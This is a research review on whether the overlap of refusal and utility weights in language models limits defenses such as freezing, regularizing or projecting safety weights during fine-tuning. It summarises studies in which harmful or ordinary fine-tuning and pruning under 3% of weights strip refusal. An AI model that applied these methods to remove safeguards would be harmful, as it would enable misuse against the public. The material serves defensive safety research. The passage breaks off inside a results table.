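# Whether the overlap of safety and utility in a language model's weights limits the protection of refusal behavior

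## What does it mean to protect refusal in the weights, and against whom?

A large language model is a program that produces text by passing its input through a long series of matrices. The numbers in those matrices are its weights, and even a small modern model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model makes a mistake (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it acquires language, facts and skills, some of them dangerous. Post-training then prepares the model for use. It includes safety training, in which the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining. This produces refusal behavior, a trained tendency to decline harmful requests. Utility is the model's performance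 on ordinary, harmless tasks, which researchers usually measure as benchmark accuracy.

Refusal and utility depend on the same weight matrices. People who receive a model often want to change it, but safety training does not add a separate part that a developer could lock before handing over the model.

### How fine-tuning wears refusal away

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, usually to make it better at one job. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as an optimization. Let θ stand for the weights of the finished model and Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. Each training example pairs a prompt xᵢ with a desired answer aᵢ, and the training program looks for the Δθ that minimizes

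Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δθ)

which is to say, the change that makes the desired answers most probable. Refusal appears nowhere in this expression. A change that teaches algebra and weakens refusal scores exactly as well as one that teaches algebra and leaves refusal alone.

In one everyday example, a company builds a chatbot for high school students by taking a model that reliably declines harmful requests and fine-tuning it on educational material. The company trusts the original safety training and takes no precautions of its own. The chatbot gets better at schoolwork, but nobody notices that it now answers some requests the original model would have declined.

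Qi and colleagues measured this effect in real models. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo for a single pass over common instruction datasets, then gave each model 330 prohibited requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies for harm from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions and answers, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, so a careless choice of settings can matter as well as the data.

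Those figures come from 2023 models and shouldn't be assumed to hold for current ones. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning newer Llama and Qwen models on ordinary clean data caused a comparatively modest loss of refusal. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, still weakened refusal substantially, though less than harmful data did. The effect also depends on the task. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues, reports that training a Llama-2 model on SST2, a sentiment-classification dataset, barely changed its harmfulness.

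It is less settled why fine-tuning on a new task weakens refusal. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict. Under either explanation, an update that improves performance on the new task also disrupts something that refusal depends on.

The *RefusalGuard* result also involves the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, a technique very common in this literature. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8, in which B has eight columns and A has eight rows, trains 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Huang and colleagues note that this makes LoRA fast and light enough for companies that fine-tune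 models for many customers.

LoRA fine-tuning can weaken refusal without changing any of the original weights, because the model's behavior depends on the sum W + BA, where W is the original weights and BA is the trained update. A protection that freezes safety weights therefore also has to constrain whatever training adds to them.

### Forms of protection

Weight-level protection means any defense that acts on a model's weights. Most versions begin by scoring each weight's importance for refusal. The highest-scoring weights form the set S of safety-critical weights.

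Freezing is the simplest form of protection. The training program keeps every weight in S at its old value (Δθᵢ = 0 for each i in S) and trains the rest on the new task.

Regularizing is softer than freezing. The program may change the protected weights, but the change is penalized, typically by an extra term in the loss such as λ Σ (Δθᵢ)². A larger λ increases the penalty, and a very large λ effectively freezes the weights. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le et al., 2026) describes two methods of this kind. Lisa alternates between the user's data and safety examples while a penalty limits how far the weights drift. LDIFS penalizes changes in the model's internal representations of its input, which constrains the weights indirectly.

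Isolating is meant to keep the new task and refusal from interfering with each other. It often uses a subspace, a set of directions, spanned by a few basis vectors, in which a weight matrix can change. After fine-tuning, Safe LoRA projects the adapter's change into a subspace chosen to be safe. SaLoRA instead adds a fixed safety module meant to stop the updates from disrupting refusal.

The remaining form of protection is to train the whole model to resist change. The developer does this before anyone else modifies the model, and it alters the starting point θ instead of restricting Δθ. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examines two examples. RepNoise pushes the model's internal representations of harmful material toward random noise. TAR first applies a safeguard and then uses meta-learning, a kind of training that takes later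 training into account, to make the safeguard harder to undo. The advantage of this approach is that the developer does the work only once, but Nguyen and colleagues note that a defense fixed in advance may fail under a long fine-tuning run or a high learning rate that its designer did not anticipate.

Protecting refusal would be easier if refusal and utility depended on different weights. Entanglement is the overlap between the weights that serve each, or between the directions of change that serve each. Several studies have measured a lot of it. Where entanglement is heavy, freezing S also freezes weights needed for the new task.

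### Who runs the training?

Freezing a weight means instructing the training program not to change it. The model file stores the weights as numbers, and marking some of them as frozen would not prevent a program from changing them. A weight therefore stays frozen only if whoever runs the training follows the instruction. Most cases fall into three situations, depending on who that is.

**A well-meaning user fine-tunes on harmless data.** The company with the school chatbot is an example. It wants to keep refusal intact, so it has every reason to keep a freeze in place, provided that it knows about the problem and the freeze does not ruin the chatbot. In 2023 Qi and colleagues suggested that the open-source community build safer training software that mixes in safety examples by default. Training software could also apply a freeze by default. This would protect people who never thought about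 refusal, and anyone who objected could switch it off.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, the customer uploads a dataset and the provider trains the model on its own machines. In the 2023 experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only training setting customers could choose was the number of passes over the data, and the weights never left OpenAI. Huang and colleagues base their threat model on this arrangement, in which the customer controls the data, while the provider controls the training algorithm and its settings and may filter or modify the data. The customer may be malicious, or may have failed to check a dataset that contains harmful material. According to the survey, the second case is more common.

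This difference in motive hardly matters for a freeze, because the provider wrote the training program and the frozen weights stay fixed on every job. But the provider cannot guarantee that the freeze protects refusal, since training on a hostile dataset may still weaken it by changing the weights that remain free. Providers could instead repeat the safety training after each job, but according to the survey they usually rule this out because it costs too much to do for every request and may damage the performance the customer paid for.

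**An attacker has downloaded the weights.** Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model. The developer controls the model's safety training but, in the survey's comparison of scenarios, has no control over later fine-tuning, deployment or use. The survey's outlook for defense in this case is explicitly pessimistic. The developer also can't correct a mistake after release because, as Bengio and colleagues stress, nobody can recall weights once they are public. Someone who steals a closed model's weights is in much the same position as someone who downloads an open model's.

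Freezing, regularizing and isolating don't constrain this attacker, who runs the training and can leave them out. The developer's moderation and monitoring no longer apply either. Only a defense already built into θ still applies, which is why research on open-weight models concentrates on training the whole model to resist change. This research aims to increase tamper resistance, the amount of effort an attacker who holds the weights needs to undo a safeguard.

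That effort, called the attack budget, is the training steps, data, computing time and money that an attacker spends. For ordinary safety training, it can be very small. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful examples, and five training steps raised the share of replies given the worst grade from 0.3% to 50.0%. Many later papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model no longer refuses. At the other extreme, someone who can afford to build a comparable model has no need to attack this one. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The range between these extremes is wide, so a defense can be useful without being unbreakable.

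### Average case and worst case

Whether a protection works depends on whom it is supposed to stop. Qi, Wei and colleagues distinguish two versions of the problem for open-weight models. In the average-case safety version, an ordinary user might accidentally remove the safeguards and deploy a less safe model. In the worst-case security version, the developer wants to prevent any adversary from removing them.

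The distinction comes from *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which traces it to two engineering traditions. People who study accidents estimate how often each kind of failure occurs and try to reduce the expected loss, while people who study attacks try to minimize the largest loss an opponent can cause. The two groups can disagree completely about the same system, because a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it.

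For fine-tuning, the average-case question is how much refusal a model typically loses when ordinary users fine-tune it, and the worst-case question is how much it loses in the most damaging run that fits within the attack budget. An attacker with a private copy can also try repeatedly. If each run independently had a 1% chance of breaking a safeguard, the chance of at least one success in n runs would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 runs and 95% for 300. A developer could truthfully report that such a safeguard survives 99% of fine-tuning runs, which would reassure the school but be of little use in judging whether a persistent attacker will succeed.

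In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make a matching distinction based on whether an adversary is present. Their "safety regime" has no adversary, and resistance to fine-tuning is desirable there because it prevents accidental misuse. Their "security regime" contains motivated attackers with varying skill and money. They exclude attackers who could afford to train a model from scratch or to distill an existing one by training a new model on its outputs.

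A defense that a determined attacker can defeat may still reduce accidents, as the earlier framework paper rightly points out. Freezing weights can keep the school chatbot from going wrong, even though someone who downloaded the weights could remove the freeze. But preventing accidents is not evidence that a defense will stop attackers. Qi, Wei and colleagues have some sympathy with judging defenses only by the security standard where models could help to cause critical harm, since failing to stop the adversary then means failing to stop the harm. Security claims also need a stated limit, and Qi, Wei and colleagues find a good model in the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for fifteen minutes.

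The provider's service falls between the two standards. The provider has to consider the worst dataset a hostile customer could upload, but not the worst training program, because it supplies the program itself.

Protection of refusal can therefore fail because an attacker has access to the weights, or because refusal and utility are entangled in them. If refusal and utility shared no weights, a provider could freeze the refusal weights without hurting performance on its customers' tasks, but an attacker with the file could still ignore the freeze. Even if everyone obeyed the rules, heavy overlap would force the provider to choose between freezing weights that the customer's task needs and leaving refusal exposed. Real systems can have both problems, and a paper that reports a broken defense does not always make clear which one broke it. Which limits on protecting refusal come from entanglement,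 and which would remain under any arrangement of the weights because the attacker runs the training?

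## How much do safety and utility overlap in the weights?

Researchers have to measure how much safety and utility overlap in the weights before they can say how many of the limits on protecting refusal come from that overlap. They can't read a weight's purpose directly, so they infer it from experiments. They set some weights to zero and test what the model can no longer do, compare the directions in which different kinds of training move the weights, or repeat the search for safety weights with new data to see whether they find the same ones. The results appear to conflict, since the best-known study isolated a small set of weights specific to refusal, while later studies found no separate safety region.

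### Scoring and removing single weights

Much of this literature builds on *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which studied the 2023 models Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat using two datasets. The safety dataset paired harmful requests with the model's own refusals. The utility dataset paired ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, with anything related to safety filtered out. The scoring used only 128 examples at a time.

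For each example x, L(x) is the same loss that fine-tuning minimizes, −log p(response | prompt). The SNIP score, which comes from research on shrinking neural networks, gives each weight w an importance for a dataset:

I(w) = average over x of |w · ∂L(x)/∂w|

The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. Multiplying it by w estimates how much the loss would change if w were set to zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.02 scores 0.01. The estimate is linear and treats each weight separately, so it can miss weights that can compensate for each other's removal. But it takes only one calculation per example to score every weight, whereas zeroing the weights one by one would take billions of experiments.

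Every weight now has a safety score and a utility score. In each row of each matrix, Wei and colleagues took the top q% of weights by safety score and the top p% by utility score, and then subtracted one set from the other:

S(p, q) = S_safety(q) − S_utility(p)

The set difference S(p, q) contains the weights that rank high for refusal but not for utility. For many values of p and q, Wei and colleagues set the weights in S(p, q) to zero and tested the resulting model on 100 harmful requests and six standard benchmarks.

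Removing less than 3% of the weights this way pushed the attack success rate close to 100%, while average benchmark accuracy stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact model. When the test also included an attacker who manipulated the prompt or the sampling of answers, removing less than 1% was enough, and accuracy stayed above 0.53. (In a model with seven billion weights, 3% is still about 200 million of them.)

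The loss of utility looks larger when accuracy is compared with random guessing. Three of the six benchmarks offer two possible answers and the other three offer about four, so guessing would score around 0.375. A fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would therefore remove almost two fifths of the model's margin over guessing. That is the largest loss consistent with "above 0.5", and many of the damaged models did better, but separating safety from utility still reduced utility somewhat.

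Removing the weights with the highest safety scores, without the subtraction, also ended refusal, but accuracy fell to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. Wei and colleagues concluded that the weights most important for refusal may also be crucial for general ability. The loss of refusal is hard to interpret here, because their test counted an attack as successful whenever the reply lacked typical refusal phrases, even if the model could no longer write grammatical sentences.

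Wei and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed directions instead of single weights. They used singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into simple components, each with its own direction, and ranks them by size. Applying SVD to a layer's outputs on refusals gives the directions that matter most for refusing. Removing the most important of 4,096 directions cut accuracy to 0.38. When they first excluded the part of the safety directions that overlapped with the main utility directions, they could raise the attack success rate on plain requests to 71% with accuracy still at 0.58.

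Wei and colleagues also measured the overlap directly with the Jaccard index, the size of two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union. It is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. Two random selections of 5% of the weights would have an index of about 0.026, because they would share 0.25% of all weights and together cover 9.75%. In certain layers, they found large overlaps between the top 5% of weights for safety and the top 5% for utility. The overlap was lower in the MLP layers, which process the information at each position in the text, than in the attention layers, which move information between positions.

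Some of this overlap may come from the formula. Both scores multiply by w, so a large weight tends to rank high on any dataset. The removal experiments have less of this problem, since they test how the model behaves afterward. Their control also indicates that the scores do carry information about which weights matter. Removing a random 10% of the weights pushed accuracy below 0.5 and weakened refusal, whereas removing the weights with the lowest safety scores left accuracy largely stable.

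Many parts of a model carry information about whether a request is harmful, but refusal may not depend on most of them, so this information can be a poor way to locate the weights behind refusal. In more than half of the model's attention heads, the subunits of its attention layers, a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the heads with the best classifiers reduced utility more, for the same loss of refusal, than removing the set difference did.

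Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a related score called Wanda, which multiplies a weight's size by the typical strength of its input. Removing 2.95% of the weights raised the attack success rate to 91% and lowered accuracy on a compact benchmark from 52.2% to 47.1%. Removing only 0.19%, all from one type of matrix, raised the attack success rate to 53% and lowered accuracy to 51.6%. The smaller removal barely lowered accuracy, but the model still refused nearly half of the requests, so the weights that are easiest to separate from utility don't account for all of refusal. They left a comparison with randomly chosen weights to future work.

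Safety and utility also overlap in neurons, each of which combines many weights into one output (Wei and colleagues use "neuron" for a single weight). *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that only a small share of neurons were important for safety, but that these overlapped heavily with the neurons important for helpfulness. It offers this overlap as a possible explanation of the "alignment tax", the loss of ordinary ability that can accompany safety training.

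### Comparing the directions of change

A score for each weight describes a finished model, but a defender worries about what further training will do to it, and training changes millions of weights at once. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) therefore compared whole updates in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They tested five models: Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.2 1B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B, where B stands for billions of weights.

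Each of these models has a base version, from before post-training, and an aligned version, from after it. The alignment update is the difference between their weights, Δ_A = W_aligned − W_base. If refusal had its own subspace, the alignment update would be a sensible place to look for it. Safe LoRA's projection depends on this idea.

Ponkshe and colleagues used SVD to find the k strongest directions of Δ_A in each matrix. If the columns of U are those directions, each perpendicular to the others and of length one, the matrix

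P = UUᵀ

projects any other update onto their subspace, keeping the part that lies within it and discarding the rest. They then fine-tuned each aligned model twice, once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They projected each resulting update Δ_T onto the alignment directions and added only PΔ_T back to the model.

Their first measure was the share of the update that survives the projection, called the energy-kept ratio:

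E = ‖PΔ_T‖² / ‖Δ_T‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in a matrix. Ponkshe and colleagues found that E rose in proportion to the number of directions kept, for useful and harmful updates alike, and rose just as fast with random directions. The harmful update was therefore not concentrated in the strongest alignment directions. If harmful fine-tuning worked mainly by undoing alignment, it would have been, and E would have been high.

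The behavior of the projected models did depend on which directions they kept. The table gives results for models that kept half of the directions, either the strongest in the alignment update or a random selection from all of them. Accuracy is on GSM8K after the mathematics training. Harmfulness is GPT-4o-mini's grade, from 1 to 5, after the harmful training.

| Model | Accuracy: before → full update | Random half | Strongest half | Harmfulness: before → full update | Random half | Strongest half |
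|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.09 | 2.61 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.53 | 1.66 |

In every model, the strongest alignment directions accounted for more of both the mathematics gain and the harm than the random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a change of a given size along these directions has a large effect on whatever the model is learning, so the directions are not specific to safety.

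That conclusion fits the table, but the effect is less even than their account suggests. In Llama-2 7B, the strongest half accounted for 52% of the rise in harmfulness, against 21% for the random half. For accuracy, the shares were 60% and 50%. The alignment directions therefore seem to matter more for harm than for mathematics in that model, which is what we would expect if they held something specific to refusal. In Qwen-2.5 7B the imbalance is reversed, and because accuracy is rounded to two decimals, neither gap is strong evidence. These directions may contain a weak signal specific to refusal, but a defense could not rely on it across models.

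A loss of general ability does not seem to explain the results. In the two smaller Qwen models, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within about a percentage point across all the projections, and the models rarely refused harmless requests. Ponkshe and colleagues also projected ten layers of the 1.5B model one at a time and found none that separated safety from learning.

### How much do two subspaces share?

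The alignment update might simply be the wrong place to look. To allow for that, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates with one another, using a measure called Mode Subspace Overlap, or MSO. For each update they kept just enough of the strongest directions to account for a chosen share of its energy. If Q₁ and Q₂ are matrices whose columns are the k₁ and k₂ directions kept from two updates, then

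MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

Each entry of Q₁ᵀQ₂ is the cosine of the angle between a direction from one update and a direction from the other. The measure is 0 when every direction in one subspace is perpendicular to every direction in the other, and 1 when the subspaces are identical or one contains the other.

In a space of 100 dimensions, one plane might contain axes 1 and 2, and another might contain axes 1 and 3. Comparing each axis of the first plane with each axis of the second gives four cosines. The cosine between axis 1 and itself is 1, and the other three are 0. The squares add up to 1, and dividing by 2, the dimension of each plane, gives an overlap of 0.5, which means the planes share half of their directions.

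The measured overlap needs a baseline, because random subspaces also overlap. In a space of d dimensions, the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/d. Summing over all k₁ × k₂ pairs of directions and dividing by the smaller of k₁ and k₂ gives an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. For two planes in 100 dimensions, that is 0.02, so an overlap of 0.5 is 25 times what chance would produce. The baseline rises with the number of directions, and two random 50-dimensional subspaces of the same space would have an expected overlap of 0.5.

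Ponkshe and colleagues compared the useful, harmful and alignment updates in pairs. Alignment training teaches a model to refuse and harmful fine-tuning teaches it to stop refusing, so if the two shared a safety subspace, their updates should overlap the most. (Their opposite directions don't matter, because reversing an update doesn't change its subspace.) All the pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped more than the harmful and alignment updates did. The harmful and alignment updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any of the five models.

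Part of this may reflect how the updates were produced, whatever the model learned from them. The useful and harmful updates both came from short training runs on the same aligned model, while the alignment update came from a much longer process that began at the base model. But Ponkshe and colleagues also made their own safety-tuned models by training the base versions only on harmless answers and refusals. The useful update then overlapped most with the safety update, and the harmful update overlapped with it much less. Shared starting points can't explain that result, because the useful and safety updates began from different models. The main findings also held for a Llama-3.2 1B model whose safety training used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

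Their last comparison was of activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a text. They gave their models mathematics problems and two collections of harmful prompts, 5,000 of each. If harmful requests had their own region of activation space, the activations for the two harmful collections should have overlapped more with each other than with those for the mathematics problems. Often they did not, and in some cases a harmful collection overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with the other harmful collection.

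Earlier work showed that a single direction in a model's activations can control whether it refuses, which seems to conflict with this finding. Ponkshe and colleagues argue that the two are compatible. A direction can strongly affect refusal in a fixed model even if refusal also depends on other things, and it may lose that role once training changes the weights. Such a direction is useful for steering a finished model, but a defense against fine-tuning needs something that persists through training.

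*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) tested whether the safety subspace stays the same across domains. For each of several subject domains, it compared an adapter trained on the domain's text alone with one trained on the same text plus safety data. The difference between the two is the correction that makes that domain's adapter safe. Safe LoRA and SaLoRA use one fixed subspace for every adapter, which makes sense only if the corrections for different domains point the same way. The cosine similarity between these corrections was 0.028, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. By comparison, an adapter and its own safe counterpart had a similarity of 0.207. The effect of safety on the activations was nevertheless shared across domains. Similar behavior can therefore come from different changes to the weights, and a subspace estimated from one domain may be of little use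 in another. The measurement doesn't rule out a larger subspace that covers several domains, but that subspace would have to grow with every domain added.

### Searching again with different data

A defender who wants to protect the safety-critical weights has to choose which data to use to find them. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) asked whether that choice matters. They reasoned that if a safety region is a real feature of the model, searches with different sets of harmful requests should find the same region.

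They tested four published approaches. SNIP and Wanda, counted as one approach, score single weights. SafeNeuron scores whole rows or columns of a matrix, NLSR scores the weights of an adapter, and SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive layers. For each approach they built ten datasets of harmful requests, one from the original paper and nine new samples, and searched for the safety region with each. They measured the agreement as

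overlap = (number of weights in all ten regions) / (number of weights in at least one region)

They then used ordinary instructions to search for the utility region, subtracted it from each safety region, and measured the agreement again. The ranges below cover the different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different cutoffs for a high score.

| Method | What it selects | Overlap across ten datasets | Overlap after subtracting utility |
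|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | rows or columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | adapter weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The first set of overlaps ranges from 0.28 to 0.72, except for NLSR on a Mistral model, where the overlap was 0.01. Li and colleagues call this low to moderate, because a fully stable region would score 1. But agreement among ten searches is a demanding test, since a weight that nine of them find and one misses lowers the score. The searches do find a common core. An overlap of 0.29 means that at least 29% of each region appears in all ten, whereas ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share almost none.

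These figures measure how much the safety regions overlap with one another, not with utility. The evidence of entanglement is that this overlap falls after subtracting the utility weights, which can happen only if utility weights make up a larger share of the regions' common core than of the regions as a whole.

The size of the fall gives a rough idea of how much larger. With SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat, taking the top 1% of weights for safety and the top 2% for utility, the subtraction reduced the overlap from 0.29 to 0.18. Suppose the ten regions together cover 100 weights, of which 29 belong to the core. If the subtraction removes *a* weights from the core and *b* weights in total, then (29 − *a*)/(100 − *b*) = 0.18. Since *b* can't be smaller than *a*, *a* is at least 13.4. On these rounded figures, at least about 46% of the core weights also ranked in the top 2% for utility, compared with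 about 2% expected by chance. As with the Jaccard index, large weights will account for some of this, because they score high on any data.

The part of the safety region that is easiest to find again overlaps heavily with utility, and the part specific to refusal depends more on the data used to find it. This makes it harder to protect only the refusal-specific part.

The result also depends on the wording and subject of the requests. Li and colleagues added datasets to the SafeNeuron comparison one at a time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the last one added was another sample from the same source as most of the others, the overlap after subtraction fell by only 3.3%, so the search appeared to have converged. When the last one was the original paper's dataset, which came from a different source, the overlap fell by 23.7%. They also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such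 as cybercrime or human trafficking. For SNIP and Wanda, the more similar two datasets were in meaning, the more their safety regions overlapped, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were much weaker, from 0.12 to 0.28. A developer who uses requests about cybercrime to locate safety weights might therefore miss some that matter for requests about violence.

Li and colleagues did not reach the comparison stage with SafeLayer. They confirmed its first claim, that the models begin to process harmful and harmless requests differently in their middle layers. But they could not reproduce the procedure for finding exactly where the safety layers end, and the result varied with the dataset.

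They suggest several explanations for the instability. Refusal may depend on different weights for different requests, or the safety region may exist but have no sharp boundary. Other weights may also take over when a defender fixes the ones already identified. They present their results as a diagnosis of the search methods, not as proof that no method built on them can work.

### Necessary weights and sufficient weights

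Much of the apparent conflict between the finding that refusal depends on 3% of the weights and the finding that it has no separate region comes from what the set difference leaves out. The weights with high safety scores fall into two groups, those that also score high for utility and those that don't. Wei and colleagues left the first group in place and removed the second, and the model stopped refusing. This shows that refusal needs the second group, but not whether it also needs the first. Utility collapsed when they removed the top safety weights from both groups, which suggests that it does.

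A small set of weights can be necessary for refusal without containing everything that refusal depends on. Similarly, pulling the right fuse in a car turns off the headlights and leaves the engine running, but the headlights also need the battery, which the car uses to start the engine. Protecting only the fuse would not keep the headlights working if the battery went flat. Wei and colleagues saw a sign of this when they froze the high-scoring weights and found that fine-tuning could still weaken refusal.

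Scattered weights and subspaces are also different mathematical objects, so finding one doesn't imply finding the other. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that is nonzero only along its diagonal has 4,096 nonzero weights out of 16.8 million, or 0.02%. If those weights are all the same size, an SVD finds 4,096 equally strong directions, and no small subspace stands out. A sparse set of refusal weights could therefore exist without showing up in the comparisons that Ponkshe and colleagues made.

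This doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Wei and colleagues isolated directions as well as single weights. But they derived those directions from one finished model's outputs on particular data, and made them perpendicular to the main utility directions. Ponkshe and colleagues looked at the directions in which training moves the weights, and made no such adjustment. A finished model can have directions specific to refusal even if no kind of training changes only those directions.

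The strongest evidence for separation comes from a more recent paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied larger models, including Qwen-2.5 with 14 and 32 billion weights, and looked for the weights a model needs to produce a harmful answer once something has bypassed its refusal. Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers and left most benchmark results largely intact. The weights that mattered for one kind of harm mostly mattered for others too, but they barely overlapped with the weights that mattered for a test of general knowledge.

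Several controls support this result. Altering a random set of weights of the same size, or the next weights in the ranking, did not have the same effect. When Orgad and colleagues used the same method to look for weights specific to factual knowledge, they could not separate those weights from the rest, so the method doesn't find a separable set for every ability. However, the altered models performed worse in some respects, most of all at following instructions, partly because they refused too many requests, including some harmless questions about financial advice.

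Orgad and colleagues found that the weights for generating harmful answers, refusing requests, explaining why a request is harmful and detecting harm are largely separate. They could also impair harmful generation without impairing refusal, and vice versa. A defender therefore can't locate the refusal weights by finding the ones for harmful generation. The work shows that entanglement varies from one ability to another, so heavy overlap between refusal and utility is not a general law about neural networks.

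They also note that removing a set of weights can show that it is necessary for a behavior, but not that it is sufficient. A model that keeps only those weights collapses. The same limit applies to every removal experiment described here.

### Limits of the measurements

All of this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. The largest models had 7 billion weights in the study by Ponkshe and colleagues and 13 billion in those by Li and colleagues and Wei and colleagues, and all three studies used Llama-2. Size may well matter, because Orgad and colleagues found that harmful generation became easier to separate from ordinary abilities as models grew. It was also easier to separate in models with safety training than in their pretrained versions. In checkpoints from the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3, the separation went beyond refusal itself only after preference training had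 begun. If refusal also becomes easier to separate as models grow, the overlap measured in a 1B model overstates the problem in a large one, but none of these studies has shown that it does.

The tests for a safety subspace are also linear, so they can only find flat structures: lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents. The weight settings that preserve refusal might instead form a curved surface. A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional curve, but the smallest flat space that contains it is a whole plane. A linear method would detect that the circle's points vary in both of the plane's dimensions, but not that they are confined to a curve. Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and in their title they claim only that safety subspaces are not *linearly* distinct.

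Each score depends on the examples used to compute it. In these experiments, "utility" usually means following short instructions or solving school mathematics, and "safety" means refusing requests from a few public datasets, mostly in English. A weight outside the top 2% for those instructions may still be essential for translation or programming. Excluding the measured utility weights therefore leaves a set that is specific to refusal only relative to the tasks tested, which may not include a customer's task.

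## Does freezing or constraining safety weights preserve refusal?

A defender who has identified some of the safety-critical weights, even imperfectly, can freeze or constrain them during fine-tuning to try to preserve refusal. Researchers have tested several versions of this, with results ranging from almost no protection to an attack success rate below 1%. Most versions reduce the loss of refusal as long as the training program applies them, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the model, the training data and how researchers measured harm.

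### The three rules

Fine-tuning proceeds in small steps. At each step the training program computes the gradient g, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves the weights a short distance downhill:

θ ← θ − ηg

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Freezing multiplies the gradient by a mask m, which holds a 0 for every protected weight and a 1 for every other weight:

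θ ← θ − η(m ⊙ g)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The step for each protected weight is zero, so its value does not change.

Regularizing adds a penalty to the loss. In the simplest version the penalty is λ‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ stands for the weights of the aligned model. Its derivative then joins the gradient:

θ ← θ − η[g + 2λ(θ − θ₀)]

The extra term acts like a spring that pulls harder the further a weight has moved. Suppose the new task pushes one weight upward with a constant gradient of −0.2. If λ is 1, the weight settles 0.1 above its old value, where the gradients of the two terms cancel. If λ is 10, it settles 0.01 above. The penalty doesn't prevent movement, so a strong and steady push from the training data can still move a weight far from its old value.

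Isolating by projection usually happens after training. If P projects onto a chosen subspace, the program replaces the finished update ΔW with

ΔW′ = (I − P)ΔW

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves an update as it was. The subtraction deletes the part of the update that lies inside the subspace. For example, if the update is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, what remains is (0, 4). Using P in place of I − P would keep (3, 0) instead. Both versions appear in the literature, because researchers disagree about which part of an update endangers refusal.

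### Freezing single weights

Wei and colleagues froze the Llama-2-7B-chat weights with the highest safety scores, then fine-tuned the rest on a few harmless examples from Alpaca. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests after fine-tuning.

| Training examples | No freeze | 10% frozen | 19% frozen | 29% frozen | 48% frozen | 67% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 52% | 40% | 38% | 34% | 23% |
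| 50 | 91% | 92% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 85% |
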